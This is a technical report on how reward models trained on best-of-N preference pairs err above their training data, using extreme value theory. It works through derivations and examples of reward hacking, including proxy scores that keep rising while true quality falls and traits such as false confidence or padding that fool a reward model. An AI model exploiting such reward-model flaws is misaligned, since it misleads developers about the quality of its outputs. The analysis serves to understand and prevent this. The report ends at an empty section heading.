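# Reward models trained on the best of N samples: what extreme value theory says about their errors and about reward hacking

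## Preference pairs, best-of-N sampling and the statistics of maxima

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number scoring the response's quality. Developers of language models use these scores to choose among several responses or to train a model to produce responses that score higher. The score is a proxy reward, a substitute for the response's actual quality, the latent reward r*, which nobody observes. The reward model learns to assign scores from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better.

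Many of these pairs come from best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N responses to the same prompt, and the one a judge picks as best becomes the preferred response in the pair. The preferred responses are therefore sample maxima. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, describes how large they tend to be, how much they vary and how both change with N. Hydrologists use it to estimate floods larger than any on record. A similar problem arises when someone uses a reward model trained on maxima to find responses better than nearly all of those in its training data.

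### Fitting a reward to pairs

The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons from 1952. Under it, the probability that response y⁺ beats response y⁻ on prompt x depends only on the gap between their rewards, Δ = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻):

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded preferences most likely, which amounts to minimizing the average, over the n labelled pairs, of

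log(1 + exp(−Δ))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, its chance is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The size of the loss's slope equals the probability that the model assigns to the wrong order, so pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further influence on it.

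The loss depends only on Δ, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged, as does adding a different constant for each prompt. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) removes this ambiguity by requiring the scores to average zero over a fixed reference distribution, but that is a convention. A score of 3 has no meaning by itself, so a reward model's errors are errors in the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt.

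Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the same loss to the language model itself. DPO replaces the reward with β times the logarithm of the response's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under a frozen reference copy. The data question is the same for DPO and reward models because both learn from the same kind of pairs.

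### Building a pair from N draws

The base distribution is the distribution of responses that the unoptimized model gives to a prompt. A response's quantile F is the share of base-distribution responses that score no higher than it on r*. If there are no ties, the best of N draws falls below quantile F only when all N draws do, which happens with probability F^N. On average, the best of 4 is at quantile 0.80 and the best of 64 is at 0.985.

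The chosen response is always this maximum. The designs differ in the rejected one:

- **Best-vs-random** takes it at random from the other N − 1 draws.
- **Best-vs-worst** takes the lowest-scoring of the N draws.
- **Best-vs-independent** takes a fresh draw from the base distribution, unrelated to the N candidates.

Pukdee and colleagues introduced the independent design as a reference case because it is easier to analyse. They also consider a variant whose rejected response is the worst of a separate set of N. In the independent design, the rejected response is a fresh draw, and on average it is better than the chosen response in one of every N + 1 pairs. This cannot happen when both responses come from the same N draws. In that case, with N = 2, best-vs-random and best-vs-worst are both the ordinary comparison of two responses.

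The reward a model learns depends on how the rejected response is selected, as well as the preferred one. If quantiles are uniformly distributed, the rejected response for N = 4 has an average quantile of 0.50 when it is an independent draw, 0.40 when it is picked at random from the other three draws, and 0.20 when it is the worst of the four. For N = 64, a random other draw averages 0.49, almost the same as an independent draw, while the worst averages 0.015.

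UltraFeedback Binarized, the dataset of about 61,000 training pairs used to train the chat model Zephyr-7B-β, uses best-vs-random pairs. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), GPT-4 scored four completions per prompt, the top one became the chosen response, and the rejected one was picked at random from the other three. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used N = 64 and paired the best response with the worst. Adding these pairs to human preference data improved their reward models about as much as adding a similar quantity of human data would have.

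Best-vs-worst pairs are also common in DPO. *BEACON* (2025) uses them with N = 16 and an existing reward model as the judge. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, uses N = 4. Another language model scores the responses from 1 to 10, and the recipe keeps a helpfulness pair only if the best response scores above 6 and beats the worst by at least 2 points. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model family, gives a reason for using the worst response. A first attempt with a better judge and mostly strong generators brought no gain, and the developers suspected that chosen and rejected responses had become too alike. They then included responses from weaker models in every set and used the worst response as the rejected one.

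These pipelines depart from the definition in two ways. They select the response that a judge scores highest, which may not be the one with the highest r*. The candidates in UltraFeedback and *Olmo 3* also come from several models of different strength, so treating them as N draws from one base distribution is an idealization.

### Two ways to optimize a reward

In best-of-m selection, the language model draws m responses at inference time, and the system returns the one to which the reward model gives the highest proxy reward. This report uses m for the number of responses drawn at inference and N for the number drawn to make a training pair. The standard measure of how much selection changes the distribution of responses is the KL divergence from the base distribution. It is the average, over selected responses, of the log of the ratio of a response's probability under selection to its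 probability under the base distribution.

The figure for best-of-m takes two lines. Let u be a response's quantile on the proxy reward. Selection multiplies the density at u by m·u^(m−1), whose logarithm is log m + (m − 1) log u. For the largest of m evenly spread quantiles, log u averages −1/m. Hence

KL = log m − (m − 1)/m

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 0.64 for m = 4, 3.17 for m = 64 and 5.91 for m = 1,000. Much of the literature treated it as an equality. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves under fairly weak conditions that it is an upper bound, and that equality holds when the reward is continuously distributed and no two responses share a score. If a prompt has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large m is, while the formula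 grows without limit. In either case, the formula bounds how far the responses have moved but does not measure whether they have improved.

The alternative is to train the language model on the reward, with a price on moving away from the base distribution. The trained policy π maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ base)

where β, the KL coefficient, is the price per unit of divergence. The optimum has a closed form:

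π(y | x) = base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For any policy, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the policy's divergence from the distribution above. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the distribution above is the optimum. The arbitrary constant in the reward cancels when we divide by Z(x), so it doesn't affect the optimum, just as it doesn't affect best-of-m selection.

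Best-of-m selection can make no response more than m times as likely as before, however high its score. Exponential reweighting has no such limit, because every additional β of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by e. Developers differ in how strongly they constrain the policy. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* sets β = 0.5 in its DPO stage. *Olmo 3* drops the KL term from its reinforcement learning, as has become common, and its developers saw no overoptimization as a result, though many of their rewards came from checking answers and running code rather than from a learned model.

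### How maxima behave

Let M_N be the largest of N independent draws from one distribution. As N grows, M_N usually drifts upward, so a stable limit requires recentring by a location b_N and rescaling by a scale a_N > 0. The Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem concerns the ratio

(M_N − b_N) / a_N

If some choice of constants makes this ratio converge to a limit that is not a single point, the limit belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull. Fisher and Tippett studied the problem in 1928, and Gnedenko established in 1943 which distributions lead to which limit (Lei, Ma and Tian, 2025, *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*). The distributions that share a limit form its domain of attraction.

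A natural reference point for the size of M_N is the 1 − 1/N quantile, the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/N. The last column of the table gives this level for N = 64 and N = 4,096.

| Limit | Upper tail | Example | b_N | a_N | Level at quantile 1 − 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, exp(−e^(−x)) | exponential | P(r* > t) = e^(−t) | log N | 1 | 4.16; 8.32 |
| Gumbel | normal | mean 0, standard deviation σ | about σ√(2 log N) | about σ/√(2 log N) | 2.15σ; 3.49σ |
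| Fréchet, exp(−x^(−α)) for x > 0 | power law | P(r* > t) = t^(−2) for t ≥ 1 | 0 | √N | 8; 64 |
| Weibull, exp(−(−x)^α) for x < 0 | finite upper end | uniform between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1/N | 0.984; 0.9998 |

*An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem* (2019) works through the exponential case. A single draw exceeds log N + x with probability e^(−x)/N. All N draws stay below that level with probability (1 − e^(−x)/N)^N, which tends to exp(−e^(−x)) as N grows. Squaring N therefore doubles the location of the maximum, log N, but leaves its scatter unchanged. Under the power law in the table, going from 64 draws to 4,096 makes both the typical maximum and its scatter eight times as large.

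When a reward is bounded above, additional draws bring less and less gain. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) study a reward equal to minus the squared distance between an answer and a target, which cannot exceed zero. The nearest of m draws lies at a distance of order 1/m from the target, so when the judge uses the true target, the average squared error of the selected answer falls as 1/m². When the judge's target is far enough from the true one, they find a finite best m, beyond which more draws increase the error.

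A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Every distribution in the Fréchet domain is heavy-tailed, but so are some outside it, such as the lognormal, which has a Gumbel limit.

Rewards are assumed by default to be normally distributed. For the normal distribution, σ√(2 log N) is only the leading term of b_N, and it is a poor approximation at the sample sizes of preference data. For N = 64 it gives 2.88σ, compared with an exact level of 2.15σ; for N = 4 it gives 1.67σ, compared with 0.67σ. The usual correction subtracts σ(log log N + log 4π) / (2√(2 log N)), which reduces the estimate for N = 64 to 2.20σ.

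Convergence to the Gumbel shape is also slow. Fisher and Tippett noted this, and Peter Hall proved in 1979 that no choice of constants makes the largest gap between the two distribution functions shrink faster than 1/log N. At that rate, halving the error means squaring N. The error is still small in the middle of the distribution. Going by the numerical results in *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (Gasull, Jolis and Utzet, 2013), the gap at N = 1,000 is about 0.015 with well-chosen constants. The limit is less reliable in the far tail. *Improving extreme value statistics* (2014) examines the ratio of the true chance of exceeding a high level to the chance under the limit. For the normal distribution this ratio soon drops toward zero, so a fit extrapolated beyond the data can be badly wrong. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) estimates the error step by step. The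 first step, a Poisson approximation, adds an error of only about log N/N. The later steps add more, and the rescaling into Gumbel form adds about (log log N)²/log N. For finite N it is therefore safer to keep F^N, which is exact, and to use the limits for the broad pattern.

The same constants give an equivalent number of draws for KL-penalized training. Multiplying a normal density by exp(r/β) raises its mean by σ²/β and leaves its spread unchanged. Setting that rise equal to b_m gives β = σ²/b_m, or roughly σ/√(2 log m). *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) derives a matching value under what it calls strong assumptions. The equivalence is loose because it matches only the centres of the two distributions. The reweighted rewards keep their full standard deviation σ, while the best of 64 draws has a standard deviation of about 0.45σ. Still, the equivalence lets us describe a trained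 policy as having a selection strength m.

Suppose each training pair comes from N draws, and someone later optimizes the learned reward to the level of the best of m draws, with m much larger than N. The best of m usually lies above quantile 1 − 1/m, and only about N/m of the chosen responses in the training data lie that high. With N = 4, m = 1,024 and 61,000 pairs, that leaves about 240 pairs, each on a different prompt. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) makes the related point that pairs without high-reward responses may fail to identify the reward at the top at all. The reward model's scores in that region are largely extrapolated from what it learned at lower rewards, and its mistakes there are its extrapolation error. Optimization favors responses whose scores are too high, which can lead to reward hacking, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the latent reward stalls or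 falls. How does a reward learned from the best of N err above the level of its training data, and at what m does optimizing it stop helping or begin to do harm?

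## The best of N paired with an independent draw

The best-vs-independent design pairs the best of N draws with a fresh draw from the base distribution. None of the pipelines described above uses this design, but it has an exact formula for the learned reward, and best-vs-random pairs come close to the design when N is large. The formula gives the target, which is the reward that minimizes the training loss given unlimited pairs and a model flexible enough to fit them. Collecting more pairs does not remove an error in the target.

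### Why the Bradley-Terry form is exact

Take two different responses to one prompt, A and B, that appear together in a training pair. Let p⁺(y) be the probability that the best of N draws is y, and p⁻(y) the probability that the fresh draw is y. The fresh draw does not depend on the N candidates, so A is the chosen response and B the rejected one with probability p⁺(A) · p⁻(B). The reverse happens with probability p⁺(B) · p⁻(A). Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds in favour of A:

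odds = [p⁺(A) / p⁻(A)] ÷ [p⁺(B) / p⁻(B)]

The logarithm of these odds is a score for A minus a score for B, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. The score is

r(y) = log [p⁺(y) / p⁻(y)]

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, who analysed the best-of-N designs, proved the general theorem in an earlier paper, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). The paper also proves a converse, that any preference probabilities that fit the Bradley-Terry model could have come from some design with independent chosen and rejected responses. It then shows that the training loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's. The loss is smallest when the two agree, so a flexible enough model learns the log ratio, up to a constant for each prompt. A less flexible model learns the closest fit, with more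 weight on pairs that occur often. With N = 16, both responses lie above the 99th percentile in only about 1 pair in 670, so those pairs get little weight.

The same ratio appears in noise-contrastive estimation, a method that learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell real data from noise. A reward model trained on best-vs-independent pairs is also a classifier of this kind, which learns to tell the best of N samples from ordinary draws.

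The preferences here are random even if the judge always picks the candidate with the highest r*, because the judge compares the chosen response with the other N − 1 candidates and never with the rejected one. The randomness in the Bradley-Terry model therefore doesn't have to come from inconsistency in the judge, which is how people usually interpret it. If two responses are almost equally likely to win a batch, each will be chosen in about half of the pairs that contain them both, even if one is far better.

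### The target as a function of the quantile

A response at quantile F wins its batch if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability F^(N−1). Any of the N draws can be the winner, so the density of the winner at that response is N · F^(N−1) times the base density. This is the standard formula for the density of a maximum, which Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026), in *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*, obtain by differentiating F^N. Dividing by the base density and taking the logarithm gives the target:

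r_target = log N + (N − 1) log F

The formula treats responses as continuous. For a response with probability p, assuming no ties in r*, Pukdee and colleagues give the exact ratio as the sum of F^(N−1−j) · (F − p)^j over j from 0 to N − 1, where F − p is the share of responses that score strictly lower. When p is tiny, as it is for most long responses, all N terms are nearly equal and the sum is approximately N · F^(N−1).

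Two other groups use the same expression for different purposes. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive it to train a language model that imitates best-of-N sampling with a single draw. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, use it to estimate how well best-of-N sampling would perform, from logged responses and the rewards observed for them. Their method needs no access to the language model's probabilities. It draws M further responses to the prompt and counts the L that score below the response in question. If there are no duplicates, an unbiased estimate of p⁺/p⁻ is

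N · C(L, N − 1) / C(M, N − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With N = 16, a response that beats 198 of 200 others gets an estimate of 13.7, whose logarithm is 2.62. The formula for the target also gives 2.62 at F = 0.99. A developer who still has the judge could therefore compute the target for a few prompts and compare it with the trained reward model's scores. Taking the logarithm does introduce some bias. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) describes the same problem for sampled estimates of log F, where the bias disappears as the sample grows.

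Since log F rises with F, the target ranks responses exactly as r* does. It doesn't preserve the sizes of the differences in r*, because r* enters the formula only through the quantile. Sessa and colleagues point out that any increasing transformation of the reward leaves log F unchanged. The gap in log F between the median response and the 99th percentile is therefore the same on a prompt where all responses are nearly equally good as on one where the best are much better.

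Whether this is a loss depends on how the reward is used. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that a meaningful numerical reward exists when the only evidence is pairwise comparisons, and they evaluate systems by how often their responses win. By that standard, the target keeps everything that matters. But KL-penalized training weighs the reward against a penalty for each unit of divergence from the base distribution, so the sizes of the rewards matter too. A reward with the same spread on every prompt cannot indicate which prompts justify the penalty for a large departure from that distribution.

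### The log N ceiling

F cannot exceed 1, so the target cannot exceed log N. Because the constant in a reward is arbitrary, this ceiling is measured from a base level, the point where the formula is zero and a response is equally common among chosen and rejected responses. For N = 16, the base level is at quantile 0.83 and the ceiling is 2.77 above it. For N = 64, these values are 0.94 and 4.16. The target extends much further below the base level than above it. Over responses from the base distribution, log F averages −1, so the average response lies N − 1 below the ceiling, or 15 units for N = 16.

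The ceiling holds for any judge. Sriraman and Block prove this for selection by a reward model, but the bounding step requires only that the selected response be one of the N draws. The chance that a given response appears among N draws is at most N times its chance of appearing in one, so no judge, even a biased or random one, can push p⁺/p⁻ above N. An imperfect judge does change the target's shape below the ceiling.

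For short answers the ceiling can be lower. If the best possible answer to a question already has probability 0.25, no selection rule can make it more than four times as likely. With N = 16, the best of N makes it 3.96 times as likely, and the target at that answer is 1.38, about half of log 16.

A trained reward model can still give scores above log N, because the ceiling applies only to the target. A neural network fitted to a limited number of pairs may continue an upward trend past that ceiling. Such scores add extrapolation error to the target's own errors.

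The target is also almost flat near its ceiling. At quantile 1 − 1/N, it is −(N − 1) log(1 − 1/N) below the ceiling. This distance is 0.97 for N = 16 and 0.99 for N = 64, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The typical best of N is therefore less than one unit of reward below the best response the model could produce, and a gap of one unit corresponds to a preference probability of 73%.

With N = 16, 64% of chosen responses lie above quantile 1 − 1/N, so a shortage of chosen responses does not explain the flatness. A response's chance of winning its batch rises only from 38% at the bottom of that region to 100% at the top, which makes a win weak evidence of where in the region the response lies.

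### Sixteen draws and sixty-four

The table gives the latent reward at four quantiles for the four example distributions used earlier, with σ = 1 for the normal. The last two columns show how far the target is below its ceiling at each quantile. They are the same for every latent distribution.

| Quantile | Exponential | Normal | Power law, P(r* > t) = t^(−2) | Uniform | Below ceiling, N = 16 | Below ceiling, N = 64 |
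|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 10.40 | 43.67 |
| 0.9375 | 2.77 | 1.53 | 4 | 0.9375 | 0.97 | 4.07 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 2.33 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.151 | 0.633 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.09 | 31.6 | 0.999 | 0.015 | 0.063 |

With N = 16, the rewards of the median response and the response at the 93.75th percentile (1 − 1/16) differ by about 9.4 units. When a training pair contains these two responses, the worse one is the chosen response about once in 12,000 times. The rewards at the 99th and 99.9th percentiles differ by only about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% probability of preferring the better response.

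The 53% follows from each response's chance of winning a batch. A response at the 99th percentile beats 15 other draws with probability 0.99^15, or 0.860. At the 99.9th percentile, the probability is 0.985. The odds in favor of the better response are therefore 0.985 to 0.860, or about 53%, only slightly better than even. A judge shown the two responses side by side would pick the better one every time, but this design doesn't include that comparison.

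With N = 64, draws at the 99th and 99.9th percentiles have chances of 0.531 and 0.939 of beating the other 63. The gap between their targets rises to about 0.57, and the preference probability rises to 64%. The gap between any two percentiles is proportional to N − 1, so the gap between these two reaches one unit when N is about 111.

A drawback of a larger N is that the pairs become less varied. The chosen response is nearly always one of the very best, and pairs of two middling responses become rare. Pukdee and colleagues tested this trade-off on synthetic best-vs-independent pairs, using a small neural network to define the latent reward. Larger N gave more accurate reward models when pairs were scarce. From 8,192 pairs upward, N = 2 did as well as or better than larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percent. They drew their test pairs uniformly from the whole range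 of responses, so the result applies to ordering in general and gives little evidence about the top percentile.

### The extreme-value form

The target's distance below its ceiling is −(N − 1) log F, which near the top is close to N(1 − F), the expected number of draws out of N that would score higher. Extreme value theory describes exactly this quantity. Halder and Pehlevan state the textbook condition for a distribution to belong to the domain of attraction of a limit law G:

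N · (1 − F(b_N + a_N z)) → −log G(z)

Here F(t) is the quantile of a response whose latent reward is t. Pukdee and colleagues do not connect their target to this condition, but the step is short. Setting z = (r* − b_N)/a_N and substituting gives, for large N,

r_target ≈ log N + log G((r* − b_N) / a_N)

The learned reward near the top is therefore the logarithm of the extreme value distribution, shifted up by log N. How it flattens depends on the domain of attraction.

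In the Gumbel domain, the target's distance below its ceiling is e^(−z), so the distance shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, each time the latent reward rises by a_N. If the latent reward is exponential, a_N is 1 for every N. If it is normal, a_N shrinks slowly as N grows, so the target flattens over a shorter range of latent reward.

In the Fréchet domain the distance is z^(−α), which shrinks more slowly than in the Gumbel case, but the latent reward rises much further. For the power law in the table, with α = 2, doubling the latent reward divides the remaining distance by four. Between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, the latent reward rises from 10 to 31.6, and the target with N = 16 rises by 0.14. Above the 99.9th percentile, the target can rise by at most another 0.015, while the latent reward has no upper limit.

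In the Weibull domain the distance is (−z)^α, which reaches zero at the best possible latent reward. For a uniform latent reward α is 1, and near the top the target is almost an exact rescaling of the latent reward. Both are flat as functions of rank. Pruszczyk and Schehr give the example of a semicircular density, which thins out toward its upper end and has α = 3/2, so the target flattens toward the top. For the reward that Halder and Pehlevan study, minus the squared distance to a target answer, α is 1/2 if the base distribution has positive density at that answer. The learned reward then becomes steeper toward the top, exaggerating the last small improvements.

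The flattening is thus a serious error when the latent reward has a long upper tail, and a small error or none when the reward is bounded. A developer cannot determine which case applies from comparisons of this kind, because they depend on r* only through ranks.

The limit gives the shape of the target better than its exact values, as it does for the maxima themselves. With N = 16 and a normal latent reward, a response at the 99.9th percentile is exactly 0.015 below the ceiling, but the limit puts it 0.047 below when using the constants that Halder and Pehlevan list for the Gumbel domain. *Large deviations of the maximum of independent and identically distributed random variables* (2015) explains that these constants are not unique, so other choices can give somewhat different figures at a fixed N.

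The target's distribution belongs to the Weibull domain with α = 1, whatever domain r* belongs to. Base-distribution responses have uniformly distributed quantiles, so −log F follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the target is log N minus an exponential variable with mean N − 1. The target therefore has a finite upper end, log N, and positive density there. A histogram of learned rewards would look bounded even if the latent rewards followed a power law. The bound also limits how much optimization can raise the learned reward.

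### Rejecting the worst of a separate N

The other independent design replaces the fresh draw with the worst of a second set of N draws. Chosen and rejected responses are still independent, so the log ratio still applies. By the same argument as for the maximum, the density of the worst of N is N · (1 − F)^(N−1) times the base density. The factors of N cancel, and the target becomes

r_target = (N − 1) log (F / (1 − F))

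Pukdee and colleagues prove that this target also preserves the ranking by r*. It is zero at the median. The rejected response is now almost never a good one, so as responses improve, the 1 − F in the denominator of p⁺/p⁻ goes to zero and the target rises without limit. In a finite set of responses, the target is finite even for the best one, but it can be very large. With N = 16, the target differs by about 35 units between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, compared with 0.14 when the rejected response is an ordinary draw.

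The next table compares the two targets near the top as functions of the latent reward t. Its entries come from substituting each distribution's upper tail into the two formulas.

| Latent reward | Rejecting a fresh draw: distance below log N | Rejecting the worst of a separate N: target |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | (N − 1) e^(−t) | (N − 1) t |
| Normal, σ = 1 | (N − 1) e^(−t²/2) / (t√(2π)) | (N − 1)(t²/2 + log t + 0.92) |
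| Power law, P(r* > t) = t^(−2) | (N − 1) / t² | 2(N − 1) log t |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | (N − 1)(1 − t) | (N − 1) log (1/(1 − t)) |

When the latent reward has an exponential tail, the second target recovers it up to a scale factor of N − 1. For a logistic distribution, where F/(1 − F) = e^t, it does so over the whole range. With other kinds of tail, the target distorts the latent reward. It grows like the logarithm of a reward with a power-law tail and like the square of a normal reward, and it goes to infinity as a bounded reward nears its upper limit.

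Assume response quality is normally distributed and N = 16. If the rejected response is a fresh draw, moving from one to two standard deviations above the mean adds 2.2 units to the target, and moving from three to four adds 0.02. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate 16, the same two steps add 31 and 56. The first target is therefore nearly flat among excellent responses, while the second rises more for an improvement among them than for an equal improvement among good ones.

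Few datasets could teach a reward model the second target, however. To learn a gap of finite size, the model needs some pairs in which the worse response wins. In this design, that happens only when the best of one set of N scores below the worst of the other, which occurs in 1 of every C(2N, N) pairs. For N = 4 that is 1 pair in 70, or about 870 in a dataset of 61,000. For N = 16 it is 1 in 601 million. A dataset with no such reversals agrees perfectly with the ranking by r*, and a model that has the ranking right can always lower the loss by widening every gap. The learned gaps then depend on the network's architecture, any penalty for large scores and when training stops. Sriraman and Block cite a related result for Bradley-Terry models in general, that the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the largest reward. With N = 16, the fresh-draw design reverses 1 pair in 17,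 about 3,600 in 61,000, which gives the model far more evidence about the size of the gaps in its target.

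## Optimizing the learned reward beyond the best of N

Suppose a reward model has learned the best-vs-independent target exactly, so that its score is log N + (N − 1) log F. KL-penalized training multiplies the base distribution by exp(r/β), which in this case is F^((N−1)/β) times a constant. Selecting the best of m draws multiplies it by m · F^(m−1). The two methods give the same distribution when the exponents match:

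m = 1 + (N − 1)/β

With N = 16 and β = 0.1, training produces the distribution of the best of 151 draws, which has a KL divergence of about 4.0 from the base distribution. Training with β = 1 reproduces the best of N, and any smaller β gives the best of more than N draws. Sessa and colleagues published the same equivalence for the reward log F, where the best of N corresponds to β = 1/(N − 1). *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* reaches the same objective by training a policy to minimize its KL divergence from the best-of-N distribution.

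No reward hacking occurs in this ideal case. The share of the policy's responses above any quantile F is 1 − F^m, which rises as β falls, so the average latent reward rises too. Mroueh proves that if the reward's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, no method can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2·KL), or 2.84σ at a divergence of 4.0. With a normal latent reward, the best of 151 achieves about 2.65σ, which is close to this limit.

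The value of m depends on the scale of the reward. The target has a standard deviation of N − 1 over the base distribution. Many pipelines rescale rewards to a standard deviation of 1, which makes the target log F plus a constant for every N and changes the formula to m = 1 + 1/β. Then β = 0.1 gives the best of 11 instead of the best of 151.

As training proceeds, the learned reward approaches its ceiling. Among the optimized policy's responses, the target's distance below its ceiling is exponentially distributed with mean (N − 1)/m, which is close to β. At m = 151 the mean distance is only 0.1, so further optimization can add at most 0.1 to the proxy reward, however much the latent reward could still rise. Any hacking of this reward must come from errors in how the model scores responses between quantiles 1 − 1/N and 1 − 1/m.

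### Few pairs compare excellent responses

In a dataset of 61,000 pairs with N = 16, about 950 chosen responses lie above the 1 − 1/m quantile for m = 1,024. The rejected responses are ordinary draws, so only about 60 of them lie above that quantile. Both responses lie above it in only about one pair.

The top 1% has somewhat better coverage. About 90 of the 61,000 pairs have both responses in it, compared with 6 if both were random draws. Raising N can't push the share of such pairs above 1%, because the rejected response is in the top 1% in only 1% of pairs, whatever N is.

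A reward model can also compare excellent responses indirectly, through how often each kind is chosen and rejected. Suppose someone knew which responses were above the 99.9th percentile and which were between the 99th and the 99.9th, and pooled the counts over all prompts. The higher group would contain about 970 chosen and 61 rejected responses, and the lower group about 8,090 and 549. In each group, the logarithm of the ratio of chosen to rejected responses estimates the target, and the two estimates should differ by 0.075. The standard error of this difference is about 0.14, nearly twice the difference. Reducing the standard error to half the difference would take about 850,000 pairs.

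A real reward model has a harder task, because it must also infer from the text which group a response belongs to.

### When scoring error decides the ranking

Let the learned score be the target plus an error with standard deviation s. Assume that the error is independent of quality, that it varies between responses to the same prompt, and that s is about the same everywhere near the top. At quantile 1 − 1/m, the target is about (N − 1)/m below its ceiling. Once this distance is smaller than s, the ranking of the remaining responses depends mostly on error. For a reasonably large N, the threshold is roughly

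m = N/s

With N = 16, an error of 0.1 starts to outweigh the target at about m = 160, and an error of 1 does so at the best-of-N level, m = 16. In KL-penalized training, the target's standard deviation among the policy's responses is about β, so error outweighs the target when β falls below s. This threshold is an order-of-magnitude estimate derived from the target used by Pukdee and colleagues, not a published theorem, and they leave open the effect on trained policies.

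Beyond the threshold, additional draws improve the result little. For example, suppose N = 16 and the error is normal with s = 1. The best of 1,024 draws by learned score averages about 0.37 below the target's ceiling. A perfect reward model would reach that average with about 40 draws. Increasing the number of draws to 16,384 only matches what a perfect reward model would achieve with about 50.

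The shape of the error distribution determines what happens as m grows. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out the limits for a bounded reward with independent error. With normal error, the average reward rises very slowly towards its maximum. With Laplace error, whose density falls off exponentially with scale b, the average reward levels off. With heavy-tailed error, it returns to the average of the base distribution.

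With the best-of-N target and Laplace error, each response's probability given a score above log N is proportional to its base probability times exp(target/b). This plateau distribution is the KL-penalized optimum with b in place of β, so selection by this reward model can do no better than the best of 1 + (N − 1)/b draws. With N = 16 and b = 0.5, the limit is the best of 31.

Independent error has a different effect in KL-penalized training. The factor exp((target + error)/β) splits into one part that depends on quality and another that depends on the error, so the policy's distribution over quality is still the best of m, provided that the error has light enough tails for the optimum to exist. But the policy also moves towards responses with high errors, which adds s²/(2β²) to the divergence if the error is normal. For N = 16 and s = 0.1, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the divergence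 due to quality from 4.0 to 6.3, and the divergence due to error from 0.5 to 50. For s = 1, a policy with a total divergence of 4.0 reaches only the best of 28, compared with the best of 151 without error.

### Errors that favour worse responses

In the cases so far, error in the reward model has made optimization less effective without pushing quality below the base average. Such error does more damage when the reward model overrates a trait that goes along with bad responses, such as false confidence or padding.

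Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that puts it at the 95th percentile of latent reward, and the reward model overrates such responses by 1 unit. With N = 16, the target at the 95th percentile is 0.77 below the ceiling, so the flawed response scores 0.23 above the ceiling and outranks every response without the flaw. This hardly matters when the reward model selects from a small sample, because the flaw rarely appears. If the latent reward is normal, the selected response averages 2.43σ above the mean for a sample of m = 100 and peaks at about 2.56σ between m = 250 and m = 300. The average falls to 2.23σ at m = 1,000 and approaches 1.64σ, the 95th percentile, as m grows.

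*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the selection strength at such a peak the hacking threshold. As selection gets stronger, the latent reward can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover.

A test at low selection strength would not reveal the flaw. Gui and colleagues prove that a change confined to the top share δ of a reward model's ranking can alter the average latent reward by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^m times that reward's full range. For δ = 1/1,024, this bound is 1.6% of the range at m = 16 and 63% at m = 1,024. They warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of responses tested.

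How bad can the selected response be? If the errors on any two responses to a prompt differ by at most s, a response can outrank the best one only when its target is within s of the ceiling. Its quantile is then at least

exp(−s/(N − 1))

For N = 16 this is 0.94 when s = 1 and 0.72 when s = 5. For N = 64 and s = 1 it is 0.98. The target falls so steeply below the best-of-N level that a moderate error cannot make a mediocre response score highest. This somewhat supports the conjecture by Sessa and colleagues that rewards based on log F are harder to hack, partly because they discourage bad responses more than they encourage excellent ones.

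The protection disappears if errors are unbounded and largest for bad responses. Gui and colleagues prove that when the error is normal with a standard deviation that depends on quality, selecting from more and more responses eventually picks those at the quality level where the standard deviation is largest. If that level is below average, the result is worse than picking a response at random. In simulations with up to 512 draws and larger errors at low quality, the quality of the selected response peaked and then clearly fell in four of six settings. In one of those four, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

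The same study suggests that current reward models seldom fail this badly at moderate selection strength. It examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, using public pools of 32 responses per prompt. The responses in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six combinations, all on one programming benchmark.

### Quality lost above the best-of-N level

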